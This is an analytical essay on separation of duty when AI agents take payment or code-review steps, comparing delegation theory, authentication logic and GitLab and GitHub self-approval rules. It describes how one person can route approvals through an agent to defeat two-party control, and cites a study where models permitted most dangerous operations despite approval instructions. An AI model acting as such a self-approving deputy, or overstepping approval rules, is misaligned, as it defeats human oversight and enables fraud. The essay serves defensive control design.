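# Whose Action Is an AI Agent's Step? Attribution to Human Principals in Separation of Duty

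## What does separation of duty require, and whose step is it when an agent acts?

Separation of duty requires different people to carry out specified steps of a sensitive task, so that nobody can complete it alone. Banks and armed forces practised it long before computers, sometimes calling it "the two-man rule". In its simplest version, two-party control, one person initiates an action, such as a payment, and another must approve it before it goes through.

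AI agents can now take either of these steps. An AI agent is software built around one or more AI models that acts in other systems, for example by looking up an invoice, filling in a payment form or submitting an approval. The rule is about how many people take part, and an agent is not a person, though it works at a person's request and is configured by an organisation. So to tell whether two parties took part in a payment, someone must first decide whose step the agent's step was. This decision is called attribution.

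### What the rule is for

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, state the general form as a policy that requires at least k different users to complete a task with n steps, where k is no larger than n. Two-party control is the case where n and k are both two. They borrow a longer example from Clark and Wilson, whose 1987 paper brought the rule into the study of commercial computer security. A company orders goods, matches the invoice to the order, confirms that the goods arrived and authorises payment. The company may not need a different person for each of these four steps. It could require three people in all, and insist only that whoever orders the goods does not authorise the payment.

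Separation of duty makes fraud harder by requiring the fraudster to find an accomplice. Simon and Zurko (1997) illustrate this with purchase orders in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*. An employee who can both create and approve an order can invent one and pocket the money. If different people hold those two powers, the theft requires them to conspire. The rule doesn't prevent this, but a conspiracy is more likely to be discovered than fraud by one person.

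Separation of duty is also meant to catch honest mistakes. A computer cannot directly check whether the goods on an invoice reached the warehouse. Clark and Wilson, quoted by Li and colleagues, proposed having a different person handle each part of the operation, so that people indirectly check the records against the world. Roger Needham had explained the general idea in 1973 using a lock that needs two keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat it.

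Both purposes depend on having two people who can each notice a problem and have a reputation at stake, but a computer compares only account names.

### Static and dynamic separation

The static form restricts who may hold which permissions. Administrators usually group permissions into roles, such as "payment preparer" and "payment approver", and bar anyone from holding both. The system then doesn't need to track individual payments to enforce the separation, because nobody has the permissions to complete a payment alone.

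Offices rarely keep duties as separate as a static rule requires. Nash and Poland (1990), in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, describe a purchasing department with data-entry clerks, purchasing officers and supervisors. When invoices pile up, an idle purchasing officer will enter some of them, and a supervisor will verify a complicated one, but the same officer never enters and verifies the same invoice. A static rule would forbid the harmless help along with the dangerous combination. It can also miss violations. Li and colleagues imagine an employee who places an order, loses the permission to order, and then receives the permission to authorise payments. He can now authorise payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once.

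Dynamic separation of duty depends on who did what in a given instance of the task. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, showed how to build it by copying the paper voucher, where signatures record who performed each step. His electronic voucher begins as a list of permitted steps: a clerk prepares it, a supervisor approves it, and a clerk issues the cheque. As people act, their names replace the roles. Suppose Tom, a clerk, has prepared the voucher and Dick has approved it. If Tom then tries to issue the cheque, the system blocks him because his name is already recorded against the first step. He can still issue cheques for vouchers that other clerks prepared.

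Nash and Poland's version comes down to three tests on each attempted step. May this user perform this type of step? May this type of step apply to this item? Does the user's name already stand against another step on the same item? For two-party control the last test is a single comparison. Writing *u*(s) for the name in the record against step s, the payment may go through only if

*u*(prepare) ≠ *u*(approve).

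The American standard for role-based access control also uses "dynamic" for a weaker constraint, which stops a user from activating two exclusive roles in the same session. Li and colleagues argue that this constraint serves a different principle, least privilege, which means giving a user no more power than the job at hand needs. The constraint keeps no history, so someone can satisfy it by preparing a payment, logging out and logging back in as an approver.

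The history-based form of separation of duty depends on the name in the record, which need not belong to whoever did the typing. Well before AI agents, attribution was a decision about who answers for a step. Sandhu wanted systems to support what he called substitution of attribution. Suppose a supervisor prepares a voucher for an absent clerk, and then no other supervisor is available to approve it. A clerk who returns from lunch can take over the credit for preparing the voucher, with the data unchanged, and the supervisor may then approve it. Nash and Poland suggest rerunning the step under the second person's name. They compare this to crossing out a signature and having someone else sign, where the new signatory takes on the responsibility that goes with the signature.

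### The assumption that every program has one user

In computer security, a principal is the party that receives authority. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder define it as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore as the "unit of accountability". Their glossary allows several individuals to share one principal, so even in the 1970s a principal was not necessarily one person.

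The classic models nevertheless tied programs to people. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) calls a running program a subject and associates each subject with a single human user, on whose behalf it runs. *Access Control* (Sandhu and Samarati, 1994) similarly describes subjects as users or programs executing on behalf of users. Under that assumption, the question of whose step it was hardly arises. If Alice's spreadsheet macro submits a form, Alice submitted it.

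Sandhu added the condition that each person should have exactly one user identity. Administrators have to ensure this, and he noted that real systems often violated it. Separation of duty depends heavily on this condition, since a person with two accounts can act as both parties. Simon and Zurko therefore wanted duties separated between users, not just between accounts, and their authorisation toolkit let administrators group all of one person's accounts. They conceded that the system could not itself confirm that the grouping was complete.

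Nash and Poland describe a manufacturer that suggested breaking the condition on purpose. Its hand-held device, with several thousand units in use, let bank officers authorise payment instructions between branches, and was designed to keep the roles of manager and authorising officer separate. For small branches, the manufacturer suggested that one person could do both jobs, which meant giving a manager two identities on the device. Auditors who accepted this were relying on everyone else in a small office to notice any abuse.

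An agent's step can have several possible owners, whereas a second account gives one person two names. As Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the user who requested the task, the actor that chose the action, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be distinct. They arrange the parties in layers: the human user, the operator who configures the agent and provisions its credentials, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tools. A user may request something that the operator's policy prohibits, and an operator may expose tools that a given user has no right to use.

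*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, "human or AI", so one agent can be the user of another. Tracing a step back to a person may then mean going through several agents.

An agent also chooses the steps for carrying out a request, whereas a macro repeats steps that its author fixed in advance. Alice might ask the agent to deal with the overdue invoices and never mention the payment it then prepares.

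### Alice, Bob and an agent in accounts

Alice and Bob work in a company's accounts department. Every payment has a preparing step and an approving step. Either of them may do either step, but never both on the same payment. The company's finance systems team has deployed an agent that can prepare and approve payments. The team picked the model, wrote the agent's standing instructions, connected it to the payment system and gave it credentials. Anyone in accounts can set it to work.

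Suppose Alice asks the agent to carry out one of the two steps. There are three candidates for the credit:

- The invoking user, Alice, whose request set the agent to work. This choice continues the older assumption and treats the agent as one more program running on her behalf.
- The operator, here the finance systems team. Sandhu considered a forerunner of this choice in 1990, when he asked what should happen once software itself decides whether to approve a cheque. Others had argued that a single program could then do all the steps, provided its programmer did not use it in production. He preferred to keep three separate programs and to forbid any one programmer from modifying all three. That moves the separation from the people who run the steps to the people who write, maintain and install them.
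- The agent itself, as a principal in its own right. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, a framework for measuring who can do what in an agent system, admit both human and AI principals, on condition that each one's contributions are individually attributable.

Unlike the other two, the operator is a team or an organisation, so crediting it with a step does not settle which of its members, if any, counts as the second person.

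Which name reaches the payment system depends on how the agent logs in. It may use a service account, such as "payments-agent", which belongs to a program rather than a person. It may instead impersonate Alice by using her credentials, so that the system has only her name and no sign that a program acted. The third option is delegation, which Wang, Li and Chen, in *On the Security of Delegation in Access Control Systems*, define between users as acting on another's behalf with access rights that the other has made available. In the stricter sense that matters for records, the actor also stays visible as a separate party, and the entry reads something like "payments-agent, for Alice". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for this kind of traceability, showing which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation.

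### How one person can fill both roles

The control can fail in two ways. In the first, Alice prepares a payment of £9,000 to a supplier and tells the agent to approve it. The agent opens the payment, finds that the amount matches the invoice, and approves it. If Alice invented the supplier and uploaded the invoice, the amount matches because she chose both figures, and no second person has looked at the payment or the invoice.

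In the second, Alice asks the agent to pay the supplier. The agent prepares the payment, the approval request comes back to Alice, and she approves it. Her approval is no check on Alice herself, because she is reviewing her own request. It looks more like proper oversight because a human has reviewed a machine's work, and it can catch some of the agent's mistakes. Alice might notice, for example, that the agent has copied the wrong account number.

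When the agent uses its service account, the record for the first case lists "Alice" as preparer and "payments-agent" as approver, and the record for the second case lists them the other way round. The names differ in both cases, so a check that compares names allows both payments.

Static separation does no better. The company could bar Alice from the approver role altogether, but she could still use its permissions by asking the agent, whose account holds that role. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem: someone who lacks a permission gets a program that holds it to use it for them.

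Impersonation happens to give the right answer here, because the record shows "Alice" twice and the system refuses both payments. But the record doesn't show that a program took one of the steps, and the protection works only while the agent uses the credentials of whoever is asking. If the agent still holds a login from an earlier job for Bob, Alice's request produces an approval in Bob's name.

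*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also advises against impersonation. It recommends that each agent have its own persistent identity and a named owner, rather than run on shared credentials or its principal's. This is sound advice for tracing faults, but a check that only compares names will then pass both of Alice's payments unless the record also includes her name. According to the same framework, an organisation can lose the link between agent and person when several people share the service account, when the agent serves many users and nobody logs which one each task was for, or when the identity system never connects agents to accountable people.

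When a person delegates the approving step to an agent, the step is still linked to that person, but it is now recorded under both the agent's name and the person's. Whoever writes the separation-of-duty check has to choose which of the two to compare with the name on the other step.

People produced false passes of this sort without any help from software. Wang and colleagues describe a company that requires two treasurers for every cheque. A treasurer transfers her role to a clerk, who prepares a cheque; she then takes the role back and approves it. Two users performed the two steps, so the comparison succeeds, although the company had only one treasurer's authority behind the cheque. (Formal work on delegation therefore tracks whose authority a step used as well as who performed it.)

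Chen and colleagues make this failure precise by identifying groups of principals who can bring about an outcome together, but not if any member drops out. In their banking example, the group has two members: a case handler who requests a compensation payment and a payment reviewer who approves it. Adding an agent to a system may enlarge the group that has to act together, which they call authority separation, or it may only add another holder of an existing power, which they call authority replication. Applied to Alice's £9,000, the method gives a group of two if the agent counts as a principal and a group of one if only people do. Because the method takes the list of principals as given, it cannot determine to whom the agent's step should be attributed.

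Using two agents does not remove the difficulty, because Alice may have set both to work, which leaves only one person involved. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) cites Microsoft guidance with an example from financial services, where one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. It also cites a warning in an industry analysis that agents, unlike a human employee, can in effect approve their own requests by routing them through each other.

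It is also unsafe to leave the rule to the agent's instructions. Jing gave three language models a standing instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then tested them on cases involving commands and files. Together, they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. One model treated the request to go ahead as the approval. Payments are a different setting, but the result is a good reason to put the check outside the model, in software that compares recorded names. That software must be told which name to use for the agent's step.

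The three candidates lead to different verdicts on the same events:

| What happened | Credit to the invoking user | Credit to the operator | Credit to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice prepares; the agent approves at her request | Alice, Alice: refused | Alice, systems team: passes | Alice, agent: passes |
| The agent prepares at Alice's request; Alice approves | Alice, Alice: refused | Systems team, Alice: passes | Agent, Alice: passes |
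| The agent prepares for Alice; the same agent approves for Bob | Alice, Bob: passes | Systems team twice: refused | Agent twice: refused |

The right verdict in the last row is not obvious. Two people made requests, but one program did all the checking, and Bob may have typed "approve everything in the queue" without opening any invoices.

Crediting the agent's step to the user who invoked it can also miss a conflict of interest. Suppose a member of the finance systems team with approval rights secretly gives the agent a standing instruction to direct certain payments to a firm he owns. Alice, unaware of this, asks the agent to clear the day's invoices, and he approves the result. The record lists Alice as the preparer and him as the approver, so the payment goes through.

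## How does the theory of delegation decide who performed a step?

When one person acts with another's permission, the step could be attributed to either the performer, who carried it out, or the source of authority, whose permission made it possible. Delegation separates holding authority from exercising it, whereas Chen and colleagues combine the two in a single principal. A check that compares one name per step can therefore use only the performer's name or the source's, not both.

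Most systems attribute a delegated step to whoever performs it. In 2008, Wang and colleagues showed how people can exploit this and proposed a rule that compares sources of authority instead. They wrote about human users, but much of what they found also applies to an agent that borrows Alice's permissions. It applies poorly to an agent with its own permissions.

### A treasurer approves her own cheque

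Wang and colleagues model a task as a workflow, which consists of steps, rules about which steps must come before others, and constraints on who performs the steps. Each constraint names two steps and a relation that must hold between the users who perform them. For separation of duty, the relation is "is a different user from". It could also be "is the same user as", or a relation the company defines, such as "has no conflict of interest with". The system tests the constraint when someone attempts the later of the two steps.

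Permission to perform a step comes with a role, and users can lend their roles to each other. In a grant, the lender keeps the role and the borrower gets it too. In a transfer, the lender loses the role until she revokes the loan. The company can restrict lending, for example by letting only clerks who are not treasurers borrow the accountant's role. Borrowers can't lend a borrowed role to anyone else. When someone attempts a step, the system checks only whether that person holds the right role at that moment.

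The fraud at the company that requires two treasurers for every cheque exploits this. In the paper, Alice is a treasurer and Bob a clerk, unlike the Alice and Bob in the accounts department. The company lets a treasurer transfer her role in case she falls ill. To steal, Alice transfers her role to Bob, he prepares a cheque, and she takes the role back and approves it. The record correctly shows Bob as preparer and Alice as approver, and each was a treasurer when they acted, but they used Alice's membership of the role twice.

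Lending a role can also defeat the opposite kind of rule, which requires one person to hold two particular roles to perform a sensitive task. If Alice holds one role and Bob the other, neither qualifies, but Bob does once Alice lends him hers.

Andreas Schaad's 2003 doctoral thesis describes an attack, which Wang and colleagues retell, that needs only one dishonest person. The policy forbids anyone to use one permission on a file and later use a second permission on the same file. The system enforces this by refusing access to anyone who currently holds both permissions. Alice, who has both, transfers the second to Bob, who only has to hold it, and opens the file with the first. She then takes the second back, gives Bob the first to hold, and opens the file again with the second.

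Schaad's attack works because the system keeps no history, and a record of Alice's first access would stop it. Keeping such records would not prevent the cheque fraud, where the history is already complete and accurate but lists only who performed each step.

### What delegation should never add

To say what went wrong with the cheque, Wang and colleagues define security in terms of what a group can do. Take any task *t* and any group of users *U*. If the members can complete the task by lending roles among themselves, they must already have been able to complete it without lending. Writing γ for the state of everyone's permissions before any loans, the condition is

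can_complete(*t*, *U*, *U*, γ) ⇒ can_complete(*t*, *U*, ∅, γ).

Inside each bracket, the second entry is the set of people who perform the steps and the third is the set of people who may lend roles. If the third entry is ∅, nobody may lend roles.

The argument for this condition is that Bob, acting on Alice's behalf, should be able to do no more than he and Alice could have done together beforehand. Alice gains nothing by lending, so the pair should be no more powerful after the loan than before it. The cheque fraud breaks the condition because the transfer lets Alice and Bob issue a cheque, which they could not do with only one treasurer between them.

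Individuals can still gain power through delegation, which would otherwise be pointless. Once Alice delegates her role to Bob, he can do more, and so can any group that includes him but not her, because the role came from outside the group.

For workflows, the paper restates the definition as a game with one player, the adversary, who picks a task and a group that cannot complete it, then assigns the steps to members one at a time. Before each step, the adversary may rearrange roles within the group as far as the company's lending rules allow. The system is secure if the adversary can never finish the task. The rearranging between steps matters because Alice's fraud depends on getting her role back after Bob has prepared the cheque.

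### Banning loans, checking at the end, or comparing sources

The company could stop the fraud at its first step by banning clerks from receiving the Treasurer role, without changing the workflow software. But it allowed these transfers so that a clerk could cover for a sick treasurer. A ban would also apply regardless of what the borrower intends to do, so Bob couldn't borrow the role even for an unrelated, harmless task.

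Sometimes a narrower ban is enough. *Access Control Policy Management* (Wang, 2009) describes a task with three steps. Alice and Bob share the role for the first two steps, which different people must perform, and Carl has the role for the third, so the task requires all three of them. If Carl could borrow Alice's role, he and Alice could finish without Bob, so the company has to forbid that loan. Carl may safely lend his role to Alice or Bob, because he then takes part as the lender.

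It is hard to find every dangerous delegation by inspection. Schaad, in *Detecting Conflicts in a Role-based Delegation Model*, simulated a department where an accountant prepares cheques, a supervisor signs them and a clerk sends them out. One employee was both accountant and clerk. When the supervisor delegated his role to that employee, the employee could do all three steps. Schaad concluded that software must check for conflicts at every delegation, since checking the initial set-up would miss this one. One remedy he suggests is to suspend a substitute's own roles while the substitute covers for a colleague. That would help in Schaad's department, but it would not stop the cheque fraud, which doesn't involve Bob's own role.

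In *Static Detection of Collusion Attacks in ARBAC-based Workflow Systems*, Calzavara, Rabitti and colleagues adapted Wang and colleagues' definition to systems where some users can assign roles to others. They built a tool that automatically searches for sequences of role changes that would let a group cheat, and tested it on 21 hospital workflows of 9 to 12 steps. One was a first-aid procedure in which the doctor who first evaluates a patient must not discharge that patient. The tool took between 29 seconds and about 16 minutes to analyse each of three versions of this procedure. The analysis was inconclusive for three of the 21 workflows, all of which required the same person to perform certain steps.

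A second approach is to allow lending and check the result when the task ends. The system lists everyone who performed a step and everyone whose role a performer borrowed. It then checks whether these people could have completed the task with the roles they had at the start, and voids the result if they could not. For the stolen cheque, the list contains Alice and Bob. Only one of them was originally a treasurer, so the system voids the cheque.

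Deciding whether a given set of people can fill all the steps is NP-complete, so every known general method can take time exponential in the size of the workflow. Wang and colleagues expect this to be tolerable in practice, because real workflows have few steps. In a two-step payment, at most four people can be on the list (two performers and two lenders), so the software has at most 16 assignments to try. Timing is a more serious drawback for payments, because if the last step releases the money, the check comes too late to stop it and the company has to try to get the money back.

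Wang and colleagues prefer a third remedy, source-based enforcement. Anyone who attempts a step must state which role they are using and whose it is. Before the step goes through, the system confirms that the loan exists, tests the constraints as though the lender were acting, and records both names. This takes almost no computing time, but somebody has to rewrite the workflow software. Calzavara and colleagues object that in many organisations such checks would be inconvenient or impossible to add.

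### Who has to differ from whom

The system now has two names for each step s, the performer *p*(s) and the source of authority *a*(s). When people use their own roles, the two are the same.

Wang and colleagues offer two types of constraint. Applied to separation of duty, a Type-1 constraint requires only that the sources differ:

*a*(prepare) ≠ *a*(approve).

A Type-2 constraint requires four inequalities:

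*a*(prepare) ≠ *a*(approve),
*p*(prepare) ≠ *p*(approve),
*a*(prepare) ≠ *p*(approve),
*p*(prepare) ≠ *a*(approve).

Nobody who performed or authorised one step may perform or authorise the other. Both types stop the cheque fraud, because Alice is the source of authority for preparing and approving the cheque.

The two types of constraint give different results in a case at a bank. Alice has the role for the first step of a task, and Bob has the role for the second. Alice is busy, so she lends her role to Bob. He performs the first step, naming Alice as the source, and then tries to perform the second with his own role. A Type-1 constraint allows this because it compares Alice with Bob. A Type-2 constraint blocks the second step because it also compares the two performers, and Bob is both of them.

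Wang and colleagues defend the Type-1 verdict on the ground that Alice took part by letting Bob work on her behalf, and that the two of them could have completed the task without delegation. This is correct by their definition, which rules out gains in power only by groups that include the delegator. But in this case Bob gained power alone. Alice may never have seen the transaction, and Bob performed both steps with no second person to notice his mistakes. Separation of duty is supposed to make a dishonest Bob find an accomplice, but here he needed only a busy colleague willing to delegate.

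Type-1 constraints have another weakness: a user with several lenders may choose which one to name, and even someone who holds a role in her own right may name a lender instead. If Bob were a second treasurer and had granted his role to Alice, a Type-1 constraint would let her prepare a cheque on her own authority and approve it on Bob's, whereas a Type-2 constraint would not.

The looser Type-1 constraint is useful when one person must do both steps. If Alice does the first step and then has to leave, a Type-1 constraint lets Bob do the second using her role, while a Type-2 constraint leaves the task unfinished until she returns. Wang and colleagues call the choice a trade-off between flexibility and security and leave it to the policy designer. Schaad and Sohr likewise consider the freedom to delegate partly at odds with strictly preserving safety. Type-2 seems the better default for two-party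 control of payments, where the point is to have a second person review the payment.

### Why comparing sources is enough to stop collusion

Theorem 1 of the 2008 paper states that a workflow system with source-based enforcement is secure in the sense defined above. Wang gives the full proof in the later dissertation. The proof needs to cover only Type-1 constraints, since Type-2 constraints are stricter.

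Suppose the theorem were false. Then some group could complete a task by lending roles internally, although it could not have completed the task before. Take the record of the finished task and replace each performer with the source of authority for that step. Three things are true of the new record:

- Everyone in it belongs to the group, because only members lent roles.
- Everyone in it was entitled to perform their step at the outset, because people can lend only roles that are their own.
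- It satisfies every constraint, because the sources are the names that the system compared.

The new record therefore shows that the group could complete the task without any lending, which contradicts the assumption. In the cheque fraud, replacing Bob with Alice would give a record in which Alice prepares and approves the same cheque. The constraint forbids that, so the system would have refused her approval.

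The proof assumes the system can trace each borrowed role to its original holder. Wang extends this to longer chains. If Alice grants a role to Bob and Bob grants it to Carl, the system keeps the whole chain and treats Alice as the source when Carl acts. Designers can add constraints that also cover Bob and Carl. The same treatment would suit an agent that passes part of its work to a sub-agent.

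### How one request can carry two names

When a payment system in a company network receives a message, it has to determine who sent it and on whose behalf. Researchers, most of them at Digital Equipment Corporation, developed a logic for this in the early 1990s. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes the logic and a working system, and *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) develops the mathematics.

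The logic treats people, machines, programs and encryption keys as principals, and any request or assertion a principal makes as something it "says". It distinguishes three ways one principal can stand in for another.

The strongest delegation relation is "speaks for", written A ⇒ B. If A speaks for B, then whenever A says something, the system may conclude that B says it too. An encryption key speaks for its owner in this way. Alice can let any other principal speak for her just by saying so. Lampson and colleagues justify this by noting that the other principal could get the same effect by asking Alice to repeat each statement. An agent that speaks for Alice has all her powers, much as if it were impersonating her, and a server that relies on the relation can treat the agent's requests as hers.

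"Quoting", written A|B, is the weakest. The principal "agent quoting Alice" says something whenever the agent says that Alice says it, and Alice doesn't have to give permission. Lampson and colleagues warn that the quotation doesn't show that Alice said anything, since the agent could be mistaken or lying.

The third relation, "for", combines quoting with delegation. To create the principal "agent for Alice", Alice first makes the statement

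agent|Alice ⇒ agent for Alice,

which means that when the agent quotes her, its words count as those of "agent for Alice". The agent accepts by making the same statement while quoting her. Lampson and colleagues require both statements because both parties contribute to whatever the compound principal says. In their system a delegation lasts for a short time, perhaps 30 minutes, and the agent must ask Alice to renew it.

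Abadi and colleagues show that "for" needs no new machinery. Imagine a delegation server D that quotes Alice whenever a delegate of hers does so. Then

agent for Alice = (agent ∧ D)|Alice,

where ∧ means that both principals make the same statement. Nobody has to build D, because Alice's own statement that she has delegated to the agent does the same job.

The compound name lets a server give "agent for Alice" different rights from Alice's own. Abadi and colleagues suggest that a file server might refuse to show a user's files to a workstation known to be malicious, even if the user has logged in there. The server might also let a trusted machine read a program that the user may run but not read. Names can be longer when more parties are involved. In an example from Lampson and colleagues, an accounting program asks to read a file, and the name attached to the request identifies the workstation,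 its operating system, the program and the user.

Recent designs for AI agents use the same idea. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) represents the principal behind an action as an ordered chain of parties, from the one who originated the request to the one who acts. Each entry includes the powers the party held when it delegated and the delegation's expiry time. The last party can use only powers that everyone in the chain has. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends login tokens that name both the user and the agent.

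A server that knows both names still has to decide whether "agent for Alice" and Alice are different enough to approve each other's work. They are different principals in the logic, so a check that merely compares the full names would pass them. Nor does it help to require a joint signature. Alice signing twice counts as Alice signing once, because A ∧ A = A. But if Alice signs together with "agent for Alice", the axioms reduce the pair to

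Alice ∧ (agent|Alice),

that is, Alice's own signature and the agent's report of what Alice wants. Whether that report counts as a second opinion is left to whoever writes the server's access rules. Abadi and colleagues say much the same of delegation in general, whose meaning they call "a matter of policy or convention".

A joint signature from two groups has a similar gap. If Alice belongs to both the preparers and the approvers, the same axioms let her alone satisfy a demand for one member of each. The logic can establish who is behind a request, but a rule that the parties must differ has to come from somewhere else, such as the constraints of Wang and colleagues. "Agent for Alice" supplies the performer and the source of authority that those constraints compare.

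### Borrowed permissions and standing permissions

Neither line of work covered AI agents, so applying the constraints to one is an inference from the definitions rather than a result proved in the papers. The outcome depends on whose permissions the agent uses, as in the earlier example of Alice, Bob and the agent in the accounts department.

| What happens | Preparing: performer, source | Approving: performer, source | Type-1 | Type-2 |
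|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice prepares; the agent approves with her role | Alice, Alice | agent, Alice | refused | refused |
| The agent prepares with Alice's role; Alice approves | agent, Alice | Alice, Alice | refused | refused |
| The agent prepares with Alice's role and approves with Bob's | agent, Alice | agent, Bob | passes | refused |
| Alice prepares; at her request the agent approves with its own role | Alice, Alice | agent, agent | passes | passes |
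| At Alice's request the agent prepares with its own role; Alice approves | agent, agent | Alice, Alice | passes | passes |
| Alice prepares; at her request the agent approves with Bob's role | Alice, Alice | agent, Bob | passes | passes |

If the agent has only the permissions it borrows from Alice, a Type-1 constraint already prevents her from filling both roles, whichever of the two steps she gives to the agent. The constraint gives the same protection as impersonation did, and the record still shows that a program took one of the steps.

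When the agent holds the approver role itself, both types of constraint fail. The agent is then its own source of authority, so all four Type-2 comparisons only check whether "agent" and "Alice" are different names. Alice instructed the agent but gave it none of its permissions, and the model of Wang and colleagues does not represent an instructing party.

The other remedies fail for the same reason. A ban on dangerous loans doesn't apply, because Alice lends nothing. A tool that searches for dangerous role changes finds none. An end-of-task check lists Alice and the agent as participants and confirms that they could have completed the payment with their original roles. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that lending adds nothing to a group's power, and Alice and the agent together could make the payment from the start.

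Human colleagues can exploit the same gap. If Alice persuades another approver to sign off her invented invoice, he acts on his own authority and the constraints are satisfied. Separation of duty allows this because he might refuse or report her. The theory thus assumes that a fraudster must persuade any other user to cooperate. Counting an agent as a user extends that assumption to a program that may approve whatever Alice asks. If the company counts only people as users, the agent's step has no user to compare until someone chooses a person to stand in for the agent.

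Agents also make Schaad's attack easier to carry out. Alice needed a colleague to hold the permission she was temporarily giving up, but an agent that accepts delegations could hold it just as well.

One way to close the gap is to give agents no standing permissions. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for authorising AI agents, lets them act only on delegated permissions and limits the purposes those permissions can serve. Alice's two attempts with the agent's own role would then use her role instead, and a Type-1 constraint would block them.

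This works only if the agent uses authority delegated by the person who made the request. In the last row of the table, the agent still has a delegation from Bob and uses it for Alice. The two sources differ, so nobody appears twice and even a Type-2 constraint passes, although Bob knows nothing about the payment. Short-lived delegations reduce the risk but don't remove it. The system would also have to tie each delegation to a particular request.

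The five-plane architecture limits the agent to powers that the requester also has. If Alice is barred from approving any payments, this limit stops her from reaching the approver role through the agent. In the accounts department, however, she may approve payments other than those she prepared, so the limit doesn't stop her from having the agent approve one that she prepared.

Quoting can record who instructed the agent even when the agent uses its own permissions. The request could arrive from "agent quoting Alice", and a stricter constraint could then compare her name as well. But an agent with standing permissions can make the same request in its own name, whereas one with borrowed permissions has to name Alice for the payment system to accept it. If the agent does quote someone, the system's only evidence of who that was is the agent's own claim. The agent would also have to quote everyone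 who shaped the step, including the member of the finance systems team whose secret standing instruction sends payments to his own firm.

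## When is the agent's step treated as the invoking user's own?

An agent with its own permissions can get past a check that compares performers and sources of authority, because the record of the agent's step doesn't have to name Alice. A simpler rule ignores permissions and attributes the step to whoever asked for it. GitLab and GitHub, two platforms where companies store and review code, apply versions of this rule to code that agents write.

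A developer on either platform proposes a change as a pull request, which GitLab calls a merge request. Colleagues review it before someone merges it into the main code, and a team can require a certain number of approvals first. This is two-party control, with the author as preparer and the reviewer as approver. Suppose Alice is now a developer and asks an agent to write a change. The agent works under a service account and opens the merge request itself. If the platform names the agent as author, Alice can approve the change she asked for.

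### GitLab records the person as the author

A flow in GitLab is a task that agents carry out. When someone triggers a flow, the service account makes the commits and opens the merge request. According to GitLab's *Composite identity* page, the platform still attributes the merge request to the person who triggered the flow.

GitLab's developer guide *Composite Identity* tells developers to credit most of what an agent writes to the service account, but they must not list that account as the author of a merge request. By default, GitLab stops people from approving their own merge requests by checking the author field. If that field named the service account, Alice could invoke the agent and then approve its change, and the check would not stop her.

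Every commit in Git, the underlying version-control software, also has an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who entered it into the repository. When the agent pushes commits directly, GitLab records the service account as the author, which shows that a program generated the code, and Alice as the committer. GitLab chose this because of an optional setting that bars anyone who committed to a merge request from approving it. The setting checks the committer's email address, so Alice must be the committer for it to apply to her.

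The committer check matters when the person using the agent did not open the merge request. Suppose Bob opens one by hand and Alice has an agent add commits to it. Bob is the author, so the author check does not stop Alice from approving the merge request. She is blocked only if the team has turned on the committer check.

The committer check can also miss Alice. GitLab may replace the committer with its own identity when it signs some commits made through its web interface or API, and the check then uses the Git author's address instead. If that author is the service account, the check won't identify Alice. The author check would still stop her from approving her own merge request.

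GitLab names the user who invoked the agent for three reasons: the agent worked at that person's direction, asking an AI for code is "equivalent to writing the code yourself" for compliance purposes, and the service account represents what the person intended.

The third reason is the weakest, since an agent can do something its user never intended. The rule can rely instead on whether Alice directed the work, which the platform can record, unlike her intent. The second reason is narrower than it sounds, because GitLab limits it to compliance and says that the attribution covers only authorship, so it doesn't determine who pays for the agent's usage, for example. It also applies only when there is a person to attribute the work to. When a flow runs without a human trigger, the service account is both author and committer.

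### GitHub discounts the requester's approval

GitHub reaches much the same result without changing the author. Its coding agent, Copilot, opens pull requests under its own name, but GitHub does not count an approval from the person who asked for them. GitHub has described this rule in at least three ways.

In 2025, while the agent was in public preview, GitHub told users in *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* that where a repository required approvals, they could not approve a pull request they had initiated by assigning the related issue (a written description of a bug or task) to Copilot. By spring 2026, GitHub had extended the rule to anyone who asked Copilot to create a pull request, and had also relaxed it. That person could approve the pull request, but the approval would not count towards the required number, and someone else had to approve as well.

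The late-2026 text, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, still discounts an approval but no longer specifies whose. It says that "your approval of a Copilot pull request won't count" and that another reviewer must approve. "Your" probably still means the person who set the task, because the preceding sentence is about Copilot finishing a task and requesting the reader's review. If it meant everyone, no other reviewer's approval could count. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, cites the page in October 2026 as a rule about the requester's approval.

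The vagueness matters for people who join a pull request later. According to the same page, reviewers can request changes by mentioning Copilot in a comment. Suppose Alice asked for the pull request, and Bob, while reviewing it, tells Copilot to rewrite a function and approves once it has. His approval counts under both earlier wordings because he neither assigned the issue nor asked for the pull request, even though he is reviewing code written at his request. The late-2026 wording could be read either way.

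Reviewers often give such instructions. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a study of how people review agent-written pull requests, classes 28.37% of the human review comments as steering the agent and 64.53% as direct review.

Whether a team needs a special rule depends on the account the agent uses. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) reports that Copilot and Devin have their own bot accounts, while pull requests from Codex, Cursor or Claude Code appear under the name of the developer who started the agent. If Alice uses one of those three, she is already the recorded author, and an ordinary rule against self-approval stops her from approving the pull request. GitHub wrote its requester rule for Copilot. If Alice uses Devin, a check that compares only the author's account with the approver's would let her approve the pull request.

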